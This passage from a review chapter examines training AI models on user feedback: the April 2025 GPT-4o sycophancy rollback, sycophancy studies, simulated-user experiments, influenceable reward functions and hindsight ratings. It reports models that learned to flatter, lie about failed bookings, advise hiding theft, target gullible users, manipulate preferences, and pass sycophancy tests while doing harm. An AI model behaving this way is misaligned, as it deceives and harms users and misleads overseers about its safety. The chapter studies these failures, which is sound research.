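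The design makes this result likely. The prompt that produces a persona is about how the user wants the assistant to respond, so it has no obvious place for what Ines owes Tom. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation with simulated users who, for example, disliked emojis or wanted short, casual answers. After only 50 exchanges with one such user, a judge preferred the trained model to the original 85 per cent of the time. But the judge was instructed to consider only matters such as style, length and complexity, and to ignore whether the answers were correct.

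In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a friendly bot for about a month. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in a standard values questionnaire for them. Its answers agreed moderately well with the person's own, but it overestimated how much people valued independence of thought and action and underestimated how much they valued tradition. A model also answered questions such as what the rich owe society as if it were each participant, and participants rated how much the answers seemed like their own. They rated answers based on their chats as more like their own than generic answers, and slightly more like their own than answers based on their questionnaires.

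By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues stress that this is evidence of how convincing the portraits were, and people may be easily convinced by a fluent account of themselves. One participant objected that he had talked to the bot mostly about his job, which was only part of his life. Still, the conversations contained evidence of people's values even though they weren't intended to collect it, and neither training method was designed to find it.

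Turning a conversation into preference pairs keeps some of what makes interaction useful. When a user complains about an answer and the model revises it, the complaint comes from someone with a stake in the answer, and the two drafts should differ mainly in what the user complained about. The answers in an ordinary comparison might differ in many ways, so a pair built from a complaint should be better evidence of why someone preferred one answer to the other.

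But the pair leaves out whatever Ines said that didn't change the draft. If she writes, "Leave out the prose, he'd never forgive me for putting that in writing", the rewritten draft omits her criticism of the prose, and her reason is kept only if the persona includes it. The model may learn that she likes short messages, even though she would have been happy to criticise the book in person.

Neither method gives the model much practice at asking questions. Suppose Ines's first request had left it unclear whether she wanted to discuss the book. In hindsight, the draft that guessed right looks better, so training makes the model better at guessing, whereas a good assistant might have asked. Unlike an assistance game, both methods take into account only the user's next reply, which usually arrives long before anyone knows how things turned out. Tom's ten days of silence would enter the training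 data only if Ines came back and mentioned them.

### When the user changes

Learning from users' conversations should make it easier for a model to keep up with people as they change. Partway through one test, Kleine Buening and colleagues switched a simulated user's preferences from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model's style soon changed to match. However, the simulated user objected to every answer in the old style, and real people don't always say when their preferences have changed.

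*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case, in which users' preferences sometimes change after a life event. It uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes philosophical questions in the Socratic style until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model must pick the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which matches her old preference.

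The best of 25 models was right 52.8 per cent of the time. This understates what the models can do in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that five models, including some of the 25, had all got wrong without seeing the history. When wrong, each of the 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than if it had picked at random among the wrong answers, but the average difference was small (29 per cent against 25).

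Forgetting doesn't explain all of this. When Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, only the relevant conversations, the models scored 27 and 58 per cent, no better than with the full six months. Adding one sentence in which the user stated their change of preference raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could use the change when told about it, but often failed to infer it.

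It isn't clear that models should always infer a change in preferences from an event in a user's life. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks, recording their preferences about food, risk, planning and other matters before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5 per cent of the events were followed by a substantial change in related preferences. An assistant that assumed a promotion had changed someone's tastes would therefore usually be wrong, and might insult them. Asking the user would often be sensible, but the benchmark doesn't let a model do so.

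A system could also keep its guesses where the user can see them. Self-distillation stores what it learns in the model's parameters, which nobody can easily read. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) adds a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, which the model revises as evidence comes in. In one test, the models predicted which flights people would choose, which involves trade-offs such as how much a shorter journey matters. The largest model's accuracy was 41.7 per cent before training, 74.4 per cent with self-distillation on the raw history and 76.0 per cent with the list.

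The list improves accuracy only slightly, but letting users read the guesses may matter more. If Ines found "prefers to avoid confrontation, 4 out of 5" on hers, she could object that this was a weakness she was trying to overcome. Without her correction, the system might keep advising silence. Hwang and colleagues warn that sycophancy is a particular risk when the guesses concern opinions or values, because the system may come to endorse the user's views rather than adapt to them. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of over-personalisation, uses the term "value-level sycophancy" for always taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models agreed with users more when given a stored profile of them, though information about the user did not increase agreement in GPT 5.1.

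Using an assistant can itself change people. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships for five days with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of their survey answers, or one that knew nothing about them. Participants' views of how competent and useful the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly through repeated use rather than personalisation. If a model kept training on their replies, growing familiarity could look like an improvement in its advice.

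## When users' approval becomes the reward

A thumbs-up needs no interpretation, unlike the complaints in users' follow-up messages, and users supply it for free. In April 2025, OpenAI made these clicks part of the reward for a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew that version within days.

### The April update

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second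 account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May and explains the training.

GPT-4o's reward combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment, and does not say how the signals were weighted or what the primary one measured.

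Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In a made-up example of how that can happen, one answer tells Ines to speak to Tom before he resigns, and another praises her for sparing his feelings. The primary signal scores the first answer 1.0 and the second 0.4, while the signal from users' clicks scores the first 0.5 and the second 0.9.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of clicks | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
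|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Adding users' approval clicks or halving the primary signal alone still leaves the honest answer with a higher reward than the flattering one. Although nobody decided to reward flattery, doing both gives the flattering answer the higher reward.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small group of users and compared their clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it, but the model had just been trained on much the same kind of approval, so this test was unlikely to show that approval was a misleading signal. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and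 later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned to let users choose among several personalities and to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction. One of its main lessons was that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus a year earlier.

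### Sycophancy in 2026

Other companies' models have the same problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, argues that the 49 per cent means percentage points. People approved 39 per cent of the time, and the most agreeable model, one of Meta's, approved 94 per cent of the time. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters thought the writer was in the wrong. Reddit commenters are not a moral authority, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to better judgement by the models.

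The researchers also ran experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. Lee reports that, on one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent. Yet people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more eager to use it again. Training on their approval would therefore have rewarded advice that made them less likely to repair the relationship.

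Newer models show some signs of restraint. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophancy in only 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. A student project in Kenyon College's course *IPHS 300* found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models reliably caught factual errors, though GPT-5 was weaker when the error came inside reasoning that looked competent. The project is weak evidence because it used only seven prompts.

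These percentages can't be combined into a trend because they measure different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers have no consistent definition of sycophancy and use the word for agreeing with false claims, excessive praise and withholding criticism. A model could agree with fewer false claims and still tell Ines that she is a wonderful friend for saying nothing.

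Many researchers blame preference labels for sycophancy, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating users and avoiding direct guidance, one model scored 47.5 per cent after learning only to predict text, 74.5 per cent after learning to imitate example answers, and 73.7 per cent after preference training. Across three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

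This is good evidence that models can learn flattery from the examples developers choose, before anyone compares two answers. It doesn't rule out users' clicks as a cause of the flattery in the April update, because the three models learned from fixed sets of preferences, while OpenAI added a signal from people using the model.

### Simulated users who could be swayed

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its accounts can't isolate the effect of rewarding approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied that effect in a controlled experiment. The users were simulated. Language models played them, and no real person received the advice. Training repeated four steps:

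1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, answered users in many conversations.
2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The researchers trained the model to give more answers of the first kind and fewer of the second.

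| Setting | What users approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a bad habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip or a table with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
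| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep the stock records consistent so no one would notice.

Most real users wouldn't reward such an answer. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the bad-habit setting with a mixture of users, and described some of them to the model as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2 per cent of users could be swayed, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

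A simple calculation shows why. Suppose sound advice gets a rating of 8 from most users but 4 from those who can be swayed, and encouragement gets 2 from most users but 9 from the others. The average ratings are then

sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92
encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14
each group gets what it likes: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02.

The third policy scores highest, so training favours it. But it improves the average by only 0.1, which a developer watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice.

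The model learned to identify gullible users without being told who they were. In a version where half of the users could be swayed and the only clue was their favourite colour, it learned to encourage the users who liked red. When the opening messages contained no clue, it identified whom to encourage during the conversation, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully with 75 per cent of the users who could be swayed and with 20 per cent of the others. A good adviser also needs to recognise who is easily led, in order to take more care with them, but the reward taught the model to use this skill against them.

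Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which helped in some settings and made things worse in others. The first was to mix in standard safety data. In the bad-habit setting this helped little, even when three-quarters of the training set was safety data. But it improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the failed booking and learned to hide it by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The judge often missed this, although it had been told that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

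Standard sycophancy tests did little to detect the problem either. When 2 per cent of users could be swayed, the model scored the same after training as before. The tests that OpenAI promised after April 2025 could miss the same problem if they only measure how a model treats an average user.

The researchers also had some of the trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The models almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but anyone who took it as a sign of moral understanding would have been misled.

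Some of the settings were unrealistic: the booking tool always failed, and users who tried something harmful always enjoyed it. The experiment therefore can't show how often this happens in real products. It does show that rewarding approval can produce such behaviour in a model with safety training. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

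### Serving people or changing them

A system that acts on the person who judges it can get a better score by serving that person better or by changing what the person believes, sees or wants. The booking model changed what users believed. *REALab* (2020), a study of this problem in simulated environments, gives the example of an assistant that changes what users want by getting them addicted to games, which would make their preferences easier to predict and satisfy. *REALab* argues that any source of feedback can be influenced in some such way.

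Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into mathematics. They let a person's state of mind θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, change from step to step, partly because of what the system does. If the person judges each step as it happens, the system's total reward is

R(s₀, a₀; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + …,

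where s is the situation and a is the system's action. The system can increase this total by choosing better actions or by moving θ to a value that gives higher marks.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want nothing else if he came to believe in them. He values the first one the system shows him at −100. By the second he is a believer, and he values that one and each later one at 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories does equally well after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three. Bob ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have appalled him at the start.

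We can't tell from the numbers alone whether this is manipulation. They could be the same for a man who hates his first piano lesson and loves every one after that. Someone has to decide which of a person's successive points of view should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, and find that each either rewards some influence that people might not want or is too cautious to be practical. The table applies five of them to Ines, who came to reject her old belief that silence was kind.

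| Whose judgement counts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ines at each moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| Ines at the start | It keeps recommending silence after she has rejected it |
| Ines at the end | It can talk her into whatever view makes her rate its advice highly |
| Ines as she would have become without it | It can't help her reach a better view than she would have reached alone |
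| Every Ines who might result, each of whom must prefer its help to no help | There may be almost nothing it can do |

The last option is the safest, and would still let it work out how long Tom could live without a salary. But this option would rule out any advice that the earlier or the later Ines would regret.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help in some cases. Carroll and colleagues discuss clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust a site less, so a system that looks further ahead avoids it. The same applies to flattery that people come to resent. But looking further ahead makes things worse in Bob's case, because his conversion increases the reward only from the third step.

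*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes a different remedy, in which the system asks for approval of one action but carries out another, chosen independently, so the action it takes can't improve its own rating. The paper's proof relies on strong assumptions about how actions distort feedback. The method also fits chat advice poorly, because Ines has to read an answer to judge it, and by then it may already have persuaded her.

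### A label given during an interaction

A thumbs-up is both a preference label and part of an interaction, so the April update and the simulated users are evidence about learning values from either source.

Labels from outside raters have an advantage here because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. It can't identify the 2 per cent who are easily led and treat them differently. Even so, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF could teach models to mislead people who were checking answers to factual and coding questions.

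On the other hand, the clicks captured very little of the information available from interaction. A user who hears that a booking succeeded may click thumbs-up, then write back two days later from the airport, angry and without a ticket. That later message is part of the interaction too, and it contradicts the click. Most of what went wrong came from collecting a judgement too early, from someone the system had just influenced, and then training the system to get more judgements like it. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system could make a similar mistake without any clicks if it persuaded Ines to stay silent and then treated her silence as evidence of what she valued.

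### Does it help to reward the true goal?

Laidlaw and colleagues, who support assistance games, write that such games "remove incentives for deception" because the assistant's reward depends on the person's actual goal, not on their feedback. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the problem to methods that treat the person giving feedback as outside the system's environment, even though the system can influence that person.

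*Observation interference in partially observable assistance games* gives an example in which this works. An assistant tries to install some software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5

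on average, so the person does better not to run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns the log on first, the person can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares the person's goal therefore has a reason to reveal its own failures. Under RLHF, an assistant can have a reason to hide them, because people give lower marks when they see an error.

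But the same paper proves that an assistant with exactly the same goal as the person may still have reason to limit or distort what the person sees. In one case, it hides software versions that it knows won't work, because it has no other way to warn the person. In another, it wants to learn which of two kinds of computer the person prefers, so it makes two computers of the same kind look different and watches which one the person picks. The assistant no longer has a reason to hide the versions if it can tell the person what it knows, or to disguise the computers if the person can tell it what they want.

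The third reason comes from human error, which talking doesn't necessarily remove. Suppose one of two settings is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. Someone who reads a long manual learns which is better and by how much, while someone who reads a short summary learns only which. Under the formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to human choice, with β at 1, the summary reader earns 3.93 points on average and the manual reader earns 3.86, because people choose more carelessly when they know the stakes are low. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual. That is harmless for computer settings, but an assistant could use the same reasoning to keep Ines from reading something that would complicate her decision.

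A bigger difficulty is finding a way to score the assistant against the true goal. The Minecraft researchers had a blueprint to score against. For a coding assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using tests that the user can't see, which would reward it for finding bugs the user had missed. This improves on a thumbs-up because charming the user wouldn't make the code pass. For chat models, they propose that another language model do the scoring, but the assistant could still raise its score by fooling that model.

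There is no such test for advice to Ines. If the system has to estimate her goal from what she writes and does, the estimate depends on its human model, including its assumptions about how its own advice affects her. *Human Control* (2023) constructs a case in which an assistance-game learner manipulates a person because its model predicts that it can correct for the effect on their later requests. If that prediction is wrong, the learner does harm. The developers could instead write the description of her goal before the conversation starts and never update it. The assistant would then have less to gain from changing her mind, but it would also ignore her if she changed her mind on her own.

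## Judgements made after people have lived with the advice

A thumbs-up usually arrives before anyone knows how the advice turned out. One remedy is to wait and ask for the rating later.

Suppose Priya wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three to buy. The chatbot confidently recommends the first and tells her it has 8K. She buys it and gives the chatbot five stars. At home she finds that the television doesn't have 8K. Her rating was sincere, but it reflected what she expected from the television rather than what she got. A chatbot trained on ratings like hers can score well by raising people's expectations.

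### Rating the outcome instead of the promise

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether this happens and whether later ratings prevent it. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products. It can see each product's price and eight features, while the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one product or none. The researchers score the real benefit, which they call true utility, as follows:

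- buying nothing scores 0;
- buying a product without the required feature scores −1;
- buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

If Priya paid $1,800 for a suitable television when another cost $900, she would score 0.5.

During training, a language model played the shopper. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model first simulated what happened after the shopper's decision, such as whether the television turned out to have 8K, and the shopper then took that outcome into account when comparing the conversations.

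The simulator's prompt can leave out what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the outcome sound better. If none of the three televisions has 8K, falsely claiming that one does leads to a disappointed buyer and a score of −1, while telling the truth leads to no purchase and a score of 0. Hindsight ratings therefore favor the truth, whereas immediate ratings favor the false claim.

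The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| When the simulated shopper gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a larger model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the chatbot's own model simulated the outcome | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means at least 71 per cent of shoppers bought something unsuitable. The chatbot's own model was a less accurate simulator than the larger one, but using it still removed most of the problem.

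Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and had each shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, which gave a measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
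| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The honest chatbot also did slightly better on general tests of truthfulness, although it was trained only on shopping.

This is strong evidence that early ratings can reward deception, but the values involved were simple. The researchers told participants what to look for, and nobody lost money or had to live with the wrong television. The hindsight was also partial, because a buyer who had paid twice as much as necessary for a suitable product learned only that it was suitable.

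### How long to wait

Simulating the outcome of Ines's advice would be much harder. A product's features determine whether it suits Priya, but nobody has a similar list for predicting whether Tom will ring after ten days. If simulated friends forgave too easily, the simulator would always favour blunt advice. The assistant would have no reason to lie, but it would learn the simulator's mistake. Liang and colleagues accept that longer and more complicated situations will need better simulations.

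They also prove how much a rater can miss by judging too soon. Suppose rewards lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If a rater compares two pieces of advice after N steps, the difference in value that the rater sees is within

γ^(N+1) · (M − m) / (1 − γ)

of the difference over an unlimited future. The largest possible difference is (M − m) / (1 − γ), so the share that could still be hidden is γ^(N+1). If each week counts 0.9 times as much as the last, this share is 48 per cent after six weeks and 6 per cent after half a year. Ines's six weeks would therefore leave a lot undecided, including whether Tom ever finishes another book. The self-distillation method for training on users' replies also uses hindsight, but only as far as the next message.

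The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same while they wait. That is reasonable for Priya and her television, but not for Ines, who changed her mind about silence.

### A month of conversations

In a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

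On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led them to talk more.

The comparison between voices is more informative because the researchers assigned them at random. People spent the most time with the expressive voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet after adjusting for time spent, users of the expressive voice were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than text users were. Time spent with a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of harm or benefit. The trial can't show whether early liking predicted later wellbeing, because participants described their impressions of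 the chatbot only at the end.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked liking over time in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning inclined to joke, express emotions and take a personal interest in the user. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

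In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but they were sadder when conversations with them ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Their interest in having an AI companion in future also rose by about 6 points. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to the versions that avoided a relationship.

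The question a developer asked at the end of the month mattered at least as much as the delay. People enjoyed conversations with the friendlier versions slightly more than with the others. They also had a stronger desire for more of those conversations, partly because the friendlier versions had created some of that desire. But the friendlier versions left people no better or worse off than the others. Kirk and colleagues rightly conclude that short-term preferences overestimate long-term approval, but waiting a month would have shrunk the friendlier versions' lead without reversing it.

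The same problem is clearer in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned people to discuss personal matters with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to use no chatbot. Users of the agreeable chatbot kept rating its conversations as more helpful, but they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before. The agreeable chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, which seems to partly explain their lower satisfaction. Even on the last day, a rating of the chatbot would not have shown this effect, because it was on how users felt about their interactions with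 other people.

The effect is small, and not every trial finds one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. The trials are stronger evidence that liking something is a poor guide to whether it helps than that chatbots generally harm people.

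### Goods that one answer can't contain

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean the reliance on immediate preferences. One of their examples is a year-long study of cancer specialists who were more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise. Each use of the tool may have been sensible, but over many uses the doctors lost skills they needed to check its work.

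Some critics of preference labels go further and claim that certain moral goods belong to a relationship and can't be found in any single answer. Respect for a person's independence is a good candidate. It is kind of the assistant to draft one difficult message to Tom when Ines asks. But if it drafts every difficult message for a year, until she no longer trusts herself to talk to him without help, it has served her badly, even though a rater might find nothing wrong with any of the drafts.

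Trust is similar, because an adviser earns it by telling the truth when a lie would be easier. When the truth is pleasant, an honest adviser and a flatterer give the same answer, so a rater who sees only that answer can't tell whether to trust the adviser who gave it.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) gives another reason to look at the relationship: a user's preferences develop through their dealings with the system. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) makes the most explicit relational argument, that moral obligations arise from sustained relationships, whether or not the AI is conscious, and grow as the relationship deepens. On this view, using a calculator creates no obligations, but confiding in a chatbot every day for six months creates substantial ones, including a duty on its designers to answer for the attachment they encouraged.

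Pasandi and Pasandi mainly ask whether an AI system could deserve moral consideration, so their argument supports the claim about labels only indirectly. But if they are right that obligations depend on the history of an interaction, a rater who sees only one answer lacks the facts needed to judge it. For example, "I'm here whenever you need me" is polite from a help desk but more troubling from a companion if the user has stopped leaving the house in order to talk to it.

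### Could raters read the whole history?

A preference label can cover more than one answer. Raters could compare two complete histories, and a reward model could score them. Suppose the assistant helps Ines with forty messages over a year. A reward model that gives one point per draft scores the assistant highest if it writes all forty for her. A rater who compares that history with one in which the assistant drafted ten and helped her write the other thirty herself might prefer the second. A reward model that takes the whole history as input can learn that preference.

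Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did something close to this with single conversations, some more than a hundred exchanges long. They used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by whether the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, take over their value judgements, or act in their place. The model rated severity on a four-level scale, and its rating was within one level of a person's more than 95 per cent of the time. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe.

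In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got more thumbs-up than average. Conversations with signs that users had gone on to act or judge against their own values got fewer than average. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". So labeling a longer stretch of conversation can reveal a loss of independence that approval ratings miss.

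Simpler ways of reading conversations can also help. Before their five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people. When they read the conversations, they noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion, so they changed its instructions.

The reply therefore shows that labels can sometimes capture such goods, though not easily. A choice between two histories provides at most one bit of information, however long they are, but a developer needs to know which of several hundred answers went wrong. Raters could mark passages and explain their objections, but this would take much longer than an ordinary comparison, and they would also disagree with one another. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which accompanied the OpenAI and MIT trial, notes that one person may see exploitation of the user's feelings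 where another does not.

The record is also incomplete. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Someone who regrets taking the advice may never come back to say so.

Even a complete record would not show what would have happened otherwise. Ibrahim and colleagues found the drop in satisfaction by comparing randomly assigned groups. No rater could have found it in one participant's history, because a disappointing month with friends can have many causes. Raters who labelled whole histories would catch visible patterns, such as an assistant that writes every message, but developers also need experiments to detect gradual effects on the rest of people's lives.

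### Learning one's values or being shaped

Waiting also gives people's values time to change. Ines may have learned something about what she values, or the assistant may have talked her into her new view of silence. Carroll and colleagues found no satisfactory rule for which judgement should count, but there may be evidence about what caused the change in a particular case.

People often treat their values as something they can be wrong about. Someone leaves teaching for another job because of its status, then finds that the status means little to them and that they miss teaching. Their disappointment is evidence of what they care about, but it may have another cause, such as an illness that winter. Similarly, Ines's relief when Tom kept his job suggests that his livelihood mattered to her more than she had realised. But if the assistant praised her every time she leaned towards candour,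 the praise could explain some of her good feeling, which would then be weaker evidence of her values.

This view assumes that Ines already had a value to discover, which some people doubt. She may have formed it during those six weeks. Even so, it matters whether she formed it in response to what happened with Tom or to the assistant's praise. The table lists checks that could help tell these apart.

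| Check | Suggests that she learned | Suggests that the assistant shaped her |
|---|---|---|
| When did her view change? | After Tom rang | After a run of praise |
| What happens when someone points out the praise? | She keeps her view | She starts to doubt it |
| What happens when she stops using the assistant for a month? | The view lasts | It fades |
| Where do similar users end up if their assistants lean the other way? | At much the same view | At whatever view their assistant favoured |

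The last check needs a randomised trial, and Kirk and colleagues ran one that comes close to providing that check. Because they assigned people at random, the friendlier versions' style must have caused the greater interest in AI companionship. That alone doesn't make the style manipulative. But people's enjoyment and their sense of being understood both declined over the month, and these would probably have held up if people had discovered something worth having. Shaping is therefore the more likely explanation, but it isn't certain, because people can also come to value something while enjoying it less, as with training for a marathon.

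Asking people whether they endorse the change is the weakest check when the influence has worked well. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted and acted on false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, that Claude had confirmed. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, and users rated such conversations higher than average. Regret therefore identifies only the cases in which people have noticed that something is wrong.

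An outsider can't check a changed value directly against the facts, as they could a false belief, but the value often depends on beliefs that can be checked. Ines's new view of silence depends partly on her belief that Tom would rather have known, and she can ask him.

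## Asking people what they mean by a value

A system can ask Ines what she means by honesty, just as she can ask Tom whether he would rather have known. If the system understands her explanation, it may be able to judge cases she has never discussed.

Blair, Larson and Law built Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that learns this way, and described it in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024). A later version of the paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), sets out the method mathematically.

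### Respect in an orchard

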